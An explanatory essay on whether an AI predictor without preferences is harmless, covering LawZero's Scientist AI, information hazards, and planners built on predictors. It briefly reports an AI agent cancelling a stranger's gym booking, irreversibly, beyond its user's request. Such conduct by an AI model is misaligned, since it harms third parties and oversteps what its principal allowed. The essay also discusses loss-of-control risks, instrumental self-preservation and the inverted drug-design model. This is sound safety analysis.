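# Is a predictor without preferences harmless? How knowledge alone can lead to harm

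## What it means to predict without preferring an outcome

In the study of artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, such as what is true or what will happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong. A very capable machine that acts freely could do great damage if its goals were wrong, and one that only answers questions seems to offer the knowledge without the danger. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but "still remains potentially dangerous".

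The hope for a harmless predictor rests on the intuition that a system that wants nothing can do no harm. This intuition is most persuasive when it starts from the laws of physics, which yield a system's later states from its present one and contain no term for which outcome would be better. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whoever is asleep under the tree. They work at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build a predictor of this kind. A simulator built on the laws of physics would predict without preferring any outcome, so prediction without preference is at least possible. The second step of the argument is that the disasters that most worry safety researchers involve a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. On this view, a system that doesn't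 rank outcomes has no reason to deceive its users or resist a shutdown, and more knowledge would improve its answers without giving it one.

Some critics reject the idea that a system can predict without preferring an outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an oracle must have goals, because it has to select correct beliefs from among many incorrect ones. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "goal" and "preference" mean.

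### A flood forecaster

A *predictor* is a system that takes a question and a context and returns probabilities. For example, a river town might use software that returns, each morning, the probability that the river will top the levee by Friday. The question is whether the river will top the levee, and the context is the upstream readings of rainfall, snow depth and soil moisture. If the software only returns probabilities, it is also an oracle.

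A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that affects which output a system selects. Suppose the readings support a 0.7 probability of disaster, but the forecasting software reports 0.9 because it ranks an empty town above a full one and a higher number gets people to evacuate. This is a preference, even though it is a kind one, and it makes the software an *agent*, a system that selects outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about.

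A further worry about agents is that they may pursue *instrumental goals*, which are sought only because they help to achieve another goal. A forecaster that wanted to keep people safe would find it useful to have the town's trust, control the floodgates, and stay switched on. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work arguing that self-preservation and the pursuit of power help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable system will tend to adopt them whatever its final goal is. If so, a harmless-sounding preference is little reassurance, and it makes sense to ask for a predictor with no preferences at all.

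*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn of the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. One way to apply this test to the flood forecaster is to suppose that the town drops its rule that a forecast above 0.8 triggers an evacuation, and that the software receives this news. The river conditions are the same, so a plain predictor still reports 0.7. If the forecast changes, the old forecast depended on its effects. The test works here because an evacuation does not affect the height of the river. Where announcing a forecast does affect the event, a plain predictor's forecast would change too, so the change would not show that the system is an agent.

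### Predicting and deciding

Philosophers have long discussed the difference between foreseeing an event and bringing it about. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) gives the example of a match that you might either predict you will lose or decide to throw. Either way, you expect to lose, but you base the prediction on evidence, such as your opponent's form, and the decision on whatever you think counts in favour of losing.

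The same distinction applies to the flood case. A hydrologist studies the gauges and concludes that the town will flood on Friday. The operator of a dam upstream, afraid that the dam will burst, decides to open the spillway and flood the town. Both now expect the town to flood. The gauge readings are evidence about whether it will flood, but no number of them can settle whether to flood it, which the operator decides because of the strain on the dam.

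Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you, credibly, that they will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime. You now confidently predict that you will take the walk, but you still have to decide to go. In her words, "no amount of knowing amounts to deciding". This is good support for the possibility of a pure predictor, since it means that knowledge can grow without limit and never become a choice by itself.

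But in the paper she mainly wants to show that prediction and decision are connected. For example, you might throw the match to save your strength because you predict you will lose anyway. A forecast can settle a decision, even one made by someone other than the forecaster.

A capable predictor will also have to forecast what agents do. To estimate the chance of Friday's flood, the software may need to estimate how likely the dam operator is to open the spillway, and perhaps how likely the operator is to lie about it beforehand. Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. An honest predictor uses its model of the operator's plans as further evidence about the river.

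### Grading a forecast without favouring an outcome

A predictor has to learn from some score, and a badly chosen score can introduce a preference nobody intended. Meteorologists faced a version of this problem long before computer scientists did. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that verification systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score that would remove the temptation.

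In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say the forecaster's true belief, its own best estimate from the readings, is 0.7. By its own lights the flood comes with probability 0.7 and stays away with probability 0.3, so the expected penalties are:

- for reporting 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
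- for reporting 0.9: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Exaggeration costs 0.04. This is no accident of the numbers. For a belief q and a report p, the expected penalty works out as q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report has no influence on the first term, which comes from uncertainty about the river; here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second term is the price of departing from one's belief, and it vanishes only when p equals q. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his values are exactly double: 0.42 and 0.50 in this example.)

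A grading method with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Under the definition in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true beliefs. If the rule is strictly proper, every other report has a higher expected penalty. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is −log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Minimising this penalty is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular method for estimating probability distributions, so proper scoring is close to standard practice in machine learning.

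Other scoring methods lack this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast prediction-market outcomes, contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which a system can increase by betting heavily on near-certain events, regardless of how good its predictions are.

A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose the town doubles the penalty when a flood arrives. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is q then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 2q/(1 + q), so a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of about 0.82. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained on the plain logarithmic score is not goal-directed, but that one trained with double weight on one class does have a preference. This preference is minimal, since it shifts every answer toward "flood" but involves no plan and no expectation about what the answer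 will do.

The arithmetic also depends on the chance of a flood staying at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports. If the report can change that chance, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty.

### What "the predictor" refers to

People who say that a predictor has no preferences may be referring to any of several objects. Bengio and colleagues give each object its own symbol.

A predictor, in one sense, is a mathematical function from questions to probabilities. In this design the function is the posterior, written P_n, which comes from updating prior beliefs by Bayes' rule on a dataset of n examples and gives a definite probability for every question. For the town, it would be the complete table of answers that a century of river records implies. The table doesn't choose anything, so it has no preferences. It can assign a high probability to sabotage at the dam without aiming to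 bring it about. Its answers can still be wrong if the records are poor or the prior is bad.

Engineers cannot compute that table in full, so they train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. Whether Q has preferences is a factual question about that particular network. Q will make errors because computing power is limited, and those errors may or may not consistently favor a particular outcome. If the developers test several versions and keep the one whose warnings the town council likes best, they have selected for pleasing the council, regardless of the function Q was meant to approximate. LawZero's design forbids this kind of selection, and LawZero argues formally that, under stated assumptions, the training it permits is unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

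People use the network together with ordinary code that decides which answers to release. In LawZero's design, this code uses the network to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some listed harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase passes a threshold, the user gets no prediction. The system therefore ranks outcomes, and this ranking affects which output it selects. The function has no preferences, and the hope is that the network has none either, but the finished product does have one, even in a project devoted to prediction without preference. Its designers put that preference there deliberately, in code that others can audit.

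Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on how much of its surroundings one includes. An existing thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that the same holds for most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapted even though the system does not adapt once training stops.

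*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system with inputs and outputs can be described as goal-directed in some way. Even a broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees "has the goal" of 20 degrees. According to the paper, calling something an agent always depends on prior choices about where its boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. The claim that the flood forecaster has no preferences can therefore be tested only once whoever makes it has specified a boundary and a test.

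### Affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence

LawZero's researchers divide agency into components, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are what a system can do. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

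*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out this scheme for LawZero's proposed system, argues that loss of control over an AI system requires all three components, so eliminating any one would be enough to mitigate most categories of that risk. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues makes the slightly weaker claim that removing one "substantially reduces" the risks. Both propose keeping intelligence high, removing goal-directedness as far as possible and limiting affordances as well, so that the safety measures overlap. Pursuing a goal also requires a lasting internal state that keeps track of it, which is one reason their predictor carries nothing over from one query to the next.

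The flood forecaster scores high on intelligence within its domain and, if all goes well, close to zero on goal-directedness. Its affordances are harder to assess because they depend on what people connect to it and how readily they follow its forecasts. Its output is only a number between 0 and 1, but if the town wires the sirens and floodgates to that number, the forecaster's power to change the world grows enormously with no edits to its code. A system with no goals has no reason to use that power in any particular direction, but the gates will still open when the number passes the threshold.

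### Harmless in what sense?

"Harmless" can mean that a system will not seek harm, or that using it will not lead to harm. The argument from the laws of physics supports only the first meaning. A predictor that ranks no outcomes will not seek harm, but it may still report a 0.05 probability of flooding on the eve of a flood because an upstream gauge has jammed, and families who trust that forecast will not evacuate. Conversely, a malicious forecaster does no harm if nobody reads its reports.

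Bengio and colleagues explicitly limit their safety argument to misalignment that arises within the predictor itself. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse of an honest predictor by people who want to cause harm.

A toy case in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how a predictor without preferences could still help someone cause harm. A user asks how likely it is that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates 55 percent, which is useful to a poisoner because it is honest. A separate check then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure will cause a listed harm, so the system withholds it. The check provides all the protection here, though the lack of preferences may make its estimate of harm more trustworthy. LawZero acknowledges that its training yields "neither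 sycophant nor schemer" but does not thereby yield a saint.

The claim that removing one component of agency eliminates most of the danger likewise applies only to loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself warns that a user could exploit a predictor with no goals to design biological weapons or write propaganda for a particular audience. It proposes the same kind of check on answers to guard against those uses, and adds that technical measures will not be enough without legislation and international treaties.

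## How a person with goals turns information into harm

A predictor without preferences can still help a person with goals cause harm. Suppose a burglar is watching two houses and knows that one of the families is on holiday, but not which. Breaking into the empty house is worth 10 to him, and breaking into the occupied one is worth −20, because the family would call the police. Staying at home is worth 0. If he picked a house at random, he would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so he stays at home. Then he asks an accurate predictor which house will be empty tonight, breaks into that one and gains 10. The predictor answered honestly and had no stake in the burglary, and the burglar's goals didn't change.

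The burglary needed four things: the burglar had a goal, he learned a fact that changed which act was best for him, he had the means to act on it (a crowbar and a free evening), and no countermeasure stopped him. If any had been missing, he would have stayed at home. Even an accurate forecast of tomorrow's rain would not have helped him, because it has no bearing on which house is empty.

The forecast also has to be accurate enough. If it picks out the right house with probability r, burglary is worth 10r − 20(1 − r), or 30r − 20, to him, which is positive only when r is above two thirds. Improving accuracy from 55 to 65 percent therefore doesn't change his decision, but improving it from 65 to 80 percent does, because burglary then has an expected gain of 4. A predictor could improve for years without helping him and then start to help him, even though neither its design nor anyone's intentions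 had changed.

Countermeasures can make the forecast useless to the burglar without any change to the predictor. If both families install alarms, the police catch him with probability c even when nobody is home, and he again loses 20 when caught. With a perfect forecast, burglary is now worth 10(1 − c) − 20c, or 10 − 30c, to him. This is negative once c exceeds one third, so he stays at home.

### Free information helps whoever gets it

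The forecast made the burglar better off, and under standard assumptions it could not have made him worse off, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) states the result as a coherent agent always preferring to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. The paper also describes two forerunners of Good's proof, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

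The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let a stand for an act, e for a possible answer to the question, P(e) for the probability of that answer, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of the act if e is the answer. The value of each way of choosing is:

- choosing before hearing the answer: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)
- choosing after hearing the answer: Σ P(e) × the maximum over a of EU(a | e)

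Someone who hears the answer before choosing can pick the best act for that answer, instead of having to pick a single act without knowing the answer. Hearing the answer first never lowers the expected value of the choice, because the person can still pick the act they would have chosen without it. It raises the expected value only if some answer would change the choice. If the burglar has to choose first, the best option is to stay at home, which has a value of 0. If the burglar hears the answer first, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

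The proof holds for any goals, because utility here means whatever the person choosing cares about. The families' losses appear in neither line. The theorem therefore gives the burglar the same reason to use the forecast as it gives a doctor to order a blood test.

Informing a criminal can sometimes leave the victim better off. Information is most dangerous when it reaches people who were held back by uncertainty, and some criminals would have acted anyway. Suppose a bolder burglar is considering one house, which has a 50% chance of being empty. He gains 10 if it is empty and loses only 5 if someone is home. Without a forecast he breaks in, because he expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. With a perfect forecast he breaks in only when the house is empty, which raises his expected gain to 5 but also halves the chance of a break-in and spares the family a confrontation.

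Philosophers dispute how far the theorem extends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and re-examines the proof's assumptions. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result fails for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that the chance of a house being empty is between 30 and 60 percent. A common reply, which Wheeler sets out, is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning. A defender can create such a downside. If the company that runs the predictor logs every question and the police can read the log, the burglar risks being caught by asking for a forecast. The theorem also covers only one person's choice, and a group that learns the same fact can end up worse off.

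### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) calls the wider problem an *information hazard*, which he defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, a predictor's mistakes are a separate problem, and making the predictor more accurate can make information hazards worse. Bostrom thinks people easily overlook these hazards because they are subtler than physical threats and because most people presume that knowledge is good.

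He classifies the hazards in two ways, first by how the information passes from one person to another. The examples below are everyday ones, like the burglar.

| Type | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The code for a neighbour's alarm |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The thought that holiday photos posted online show which houses are empty |
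| Attention hazard | A reminder of something people already know | A newspaper article about spare keys under doormats |
| Template hazard | An example to copy | A film in which the thief poses as a meter reader |
| Signalling hazard | Behaviour that gives away something about the sender | A very expensive lock, which suggests that the owner has something worth stealing |
| Evocation hazard | A way of presenting something that sets off an unwelcome state of mind | A photograph of a ransacked bedroom that keeps a reader awake, when the burglary rate would not have |

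Bostrom also sorts the hazards by their effects. The burglar's forecast is an adversarial risk, in which information strengthens an opponent. Other risks affect social organisation and markets. For example, an employee who learns that most colleagues pad their expenses may start doing it too. Information can also lead to irrationality and error, as when a teacher who has seen a pupil's earlier marks grades the next essay less fairly. It can spoil something people value, such as the ending of a detective novel. Risks from information technology include a leaked password that lets a stranger empty a bank account. Finally, development carries risks because progress in a field can give people new powers with bad side effects, as when better engines led to traffic jams.

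Many of these hazards require no malice. When a user does intend harm, a predictor that only returns probabilities supplies data, but the user has to supply the idea by thinking of the question. This offers only limited protection against users who can't think of harmful questions, because a program can try thousands of them. Researchers showed this when they inverted a drug-discovery model so that it proposed toxic molecules.

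### Whether knowledge is enough

Some kinds of harm take skill that a person cannot get from text, so an accurate answer may not be enough to cause them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with practical work that has both medical and hostile uses.

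The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no written procedures, a well-equipped laboratory, and as many attempts as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

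The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so, which is not a significant difference. The clearest sign that the models helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (P = 0.059). Among participants who kept up their attendance, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

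Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were no more often correct. A novice may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Some of the missing knowledge was also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text.

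The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

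These results do not settle the matter for later models. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and several generations of models have come out since. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis and in writing procedures, the tasks where the models in the trial gave users poor help. People are also getting better at using language models, and developers can connect the models to tools that automate laboratory work. The researchers warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

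The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attempt, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. All of them were beginners, who lacked skill as well as information. A trained biologist with a hostile goal would already have much of the skill and might lack only the information.

### Taking the knowledge out of a model

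In computing, a person needs much less beyond information to cause harm. An attack on software is itself software, so a system that writes one has supplied both the information and most of the means. Developers usually filter what a model releases, as LawZero's design would, but this works only while they control the model. Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run it. A user can then leave the filter out, and the company cannot recall the copy.

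The Chinese company Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Kimi is an agent that carries out tasks, not a pure predictor, but Moonshot's response dealt with the model's knowledge. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the practice tasks. For the public version, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

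Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test that requires the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3.

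Removing the dangerous material helped only a little, probably because most of the ability does not come from that material. Someone who understands how programs work can often figure out how they break, and the same seems to be true of a model trained broadly on code. This makes it harder to make a very capable predictor safe by leaving things out of its data, since the ability to infer what it has not read is what makes a predictor good.

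Moonshot defends the release by saying that it aimed not to let attackers do more than they already could with existing models, and it ranks K3.1 Pro below closed models released three or more months earlier. It also argues that open weights help defenders, who can use the model to check old code, and says it wants the capability to spread gradually. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run its own tests on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to roughly match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. This supports Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the leaders. It also means that attackers can now use, without any filter, capabilities whose use a closed developer could still supervise in the summer.

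### Keeping a discovery secret

Another response is to let the system find the dangerous fact and then keep it from anyone who might misuse it. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematical methods that keep messages and payments private) that protects the internet. Their researchers came across the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

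This case closely resembles the burglar's. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Many people have had a motive to read other people's messages, and some have had the means, but they did not know about the weaknesses. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses, but it takes time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to it by several years, to the first half of 2027. Secrecy is useful mainly because it gives everyone else time to switch as well.

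Publishing an attack is less risky when no system in use is vulnerable to it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened form of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in production, so an attacker had little to gain from reading about them.

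Secrecy of this kind is never complete, because the companies had to announce that weaknesses exist and that AI systems can find them in order to persuade others to switch. In Bostrom's terms, that announcement is an idea hazard even without the details. Saying nothing also has drawbacks. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, but she also describes ten days of alarmed rumours about AI and encryption when the public had few facts to check them against.

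Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of her field, opposes slowing research because its discoveries could be dangerous (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, and that defenders may need time before the details come out. But she argues that people come to trust a cryptographic system because it has survived attempts to break it, so they have little reason to trust one that nobody has attacked. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of companies. If legitimate researchers slow down, hostile ones may find the same weakness first and keep it to themselves. AI can help to design stronger systems as well as break weak ones.

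Goldwasser has an interest in the outcome because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others without that stake agree with her on the main point. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who does not admire the AI industry, wrote on social media, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze 2026).

Her argument is strong for cryptography because anyone can find the facts and defenders have something to switch to. A pause by the leading laboratories might still delay attackers who depend on their models or papers, a benefit she gives little weight. The argument is also harder to apply to biology. Engineers can replace a weak cipher within a few years, but nobody can replace the human immune system, and a vaccine against a new pathogen takes time to develop, make and distribute. When countermeasures are slow or don't exist, delaying discovery is more valuable, and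 so is limiting who may use the predictor and what they may ask it.

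## How searching over predictions turns a forecast into a plan

The burglar in the earlier example had to think of his own question. A short program could have turned the predictor into a planner by running it on every possible burglary and printing the most profitable one.

The program lists the available actions. For each one it queries the predictor for the probability of every outcome, scores the outcomes and adds up the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Then it returns the action with the highest total. In symbols, it returns the action a that maximises

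Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if someone takes action a, and U(o) is the score of that outcome. The predictor supplies only P. Somebody else supplies U and the list of actions.

Suppose the river town has three options before Friday's storm. The town council scores a flood at −100 and a dry town at 0. A land speculator who hopes to buy ruined houses cheaply scores a flood at +100.

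| Action | Probability that the town stays dry | Total for the council | Total for the speculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.30 | −70 | 70 |
| Sandbag the levee | 0.60 | −40 | 40 |
| Sandbag the levee and run pumps | 0.90 | −10 | 10 |

The program's plan for the council is to use sandbags and pumps, and its plan for the speculator is to make sure that nobody does anything. Both plans come from the same predictor and the same probabilities. Only U contains a preference, so inspecting the predictor would not reveal which plan the program was about to produce.

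A developer cannot keep a predictor from becoming part of a planner just by leaving preferences out of it, because anyone who can send it enough questions can write a program that queries it about many possible actions and picks the one whose predicted outcome they prefer.

### A drug-design program with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, showed how little has to change to make such a search dangerous. It designs medicines with software that proposes new molecules and uses a toxicity predictor to avoid harmful ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made the software favour toxicity instead. The software proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make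 Chemical Weapons*. Urbina and his colleagues published the result in 2022.

In the formula, they reversed the sign of one part of U. A chemist can use the same predictions about which molecules are poisonous to avoid those molecules or to find them. Urbina said the exercise was no different from the company's ordinary work.

The demonstration is weak evidence about weapons. The researchers decided on ethical grounds not to narrow the list further, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) warn in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a more recent review of computational drug design, that a molecule can meet a model's criteria even if it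 is physically impossible or cannot be synthesised.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objects that the finding was hardly new, because anyone in the field knows that a method for lowering predicted toxicity can also raise it. He adds that no model reliably predicts whether a molecule is practical to make, and that anyone intent on such a crime doesn't need new poisons because existing ones are deadly enough. He concludes that the publicity may lead to regulation that hampers honest research without making anyone safer.

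He is probably right about the threat from this particular list, but his first objection supports the general point about planners. If everyone in the field knows that the scoring can run in either direction, they also know that the ordinary program's safety comes from the people who set the score.

### Side effects nobody asked about

A planner can also do harm when everyone involved means well. Suppose the council lets a program draw up a longer list of options, and it adds breaching the levee on the opposite bank. The breach would flood a village of several hundred people, but it would keep the town dry with probability 0.97, compared with 0.90 for sandbags and pumps.

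The council asked for the plan most likely to keep the town dry, so the program returns the breach. Under the council's scoring, which leaves out the village, the breach scores −3 and the pumps score −10. The answer would have changed if the council had counted the loss of the village as more than 7 points, on a scale where the loss of the town counts for 100.

The predictor did not lie. If someone had asked whether the village would flood after a breach, it would have returned a probability close to 1, but nobody asked. A system without preferences has no motive to deceive the council or to volunteer a warning. A human engineer given the council's question would have mentioned the village at once, because she cares about the people who live there, or at least about keeping her job.

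The more options a program examines, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for a reason its users would hate. People who list options by hand leave out the monstrous ones without noticing, but a program that generates options mechanically won't exclude them unless someone programs it to.

A small case of this kind happened in Australia in 2026, when a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. As Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount from press reports, the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user up to third. He had not told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it could not restore the booking. The agent was acting on its own, unlike an oracle answering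 a question, but the man's request had the same gap as the council's because it covered only his own place in the queue.

One remedy is to have the program also query the predictor about each plan's side effects on the village, the drinking water, the bridges and so on. The program can work through thousands of questions quickly, but somebody has to write them, and the harms most likely to be missed are the ones nobody thought to ask about.

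The council could also ask the predictor, more broadly, how likely it is that most residents of the whole valley would object if they saw everything that followed from this plan. This is still a request for a prediction, so the predictor needs no values of its own to answer it. Asking this would have caught the breach, but it would work less well for harms that people would never trace back to the plan, or for plans that changed what people object to.

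### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The predictions in the flood example were all correct. Real predictions contain errors, and a search tends to pick out the errors that flatter.

Suppose a program compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates of these values are right on average, but each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The program returns the plan with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 2.5, even though the plan's true value is 0.

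Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated the averages for up to ten alternatives. For longer lists, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the average highest estimate among n alternatives as approximately (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

| Number of worthless plans compared | Average apparent value of the best-looking one |
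|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The exaggeration keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The same effect probably influenced the predictions for the drug company's 40,000 molecules. Scientific American reported that many of the new ones had higher predicted toxicity than a notorious nerve agent, and the most exaggerated predictions are likely to be at the top of a list that long.

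The effect doesn't depend on the plans being equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that compares the chosen plan with the truly best plan. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, since the program picked the highest estimate. Its true value is at most the best plan's true value. The program therefore overestimates the chosen plan by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, which is zero on average.

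Large differences between the plans' true values shrink the problem. If three plans have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the search finds the best one 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a mistake in the simulation. Errors shared by all the plans also do less harm. If the predictor overestimates the strength of the levee, and every plan relies on the levee equally, all the estimates are too high by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

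Searching is still useful. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as large as before. The best-looking plan now appears to be worth about 3.5, and its real value averages about 1.8, compared with 0 for a plan picked at random. The council would be wrong to believe the 3.5, and might accept a serious drawback because of it.

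Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and using Bayes' rule to combine it with prior beliefs. In the example just given, this means halving every estimate. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which plan ranks first. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 2.0 with an error of 0.5, and an exotic plan has an estimate of 2.5 with an error of 2. With the same prior beliefs, Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 1.6 and the second to 0.5. An uncorrected search is biased toward exotic plans because the predictor has little data on similar cases and so makes large errors about them.

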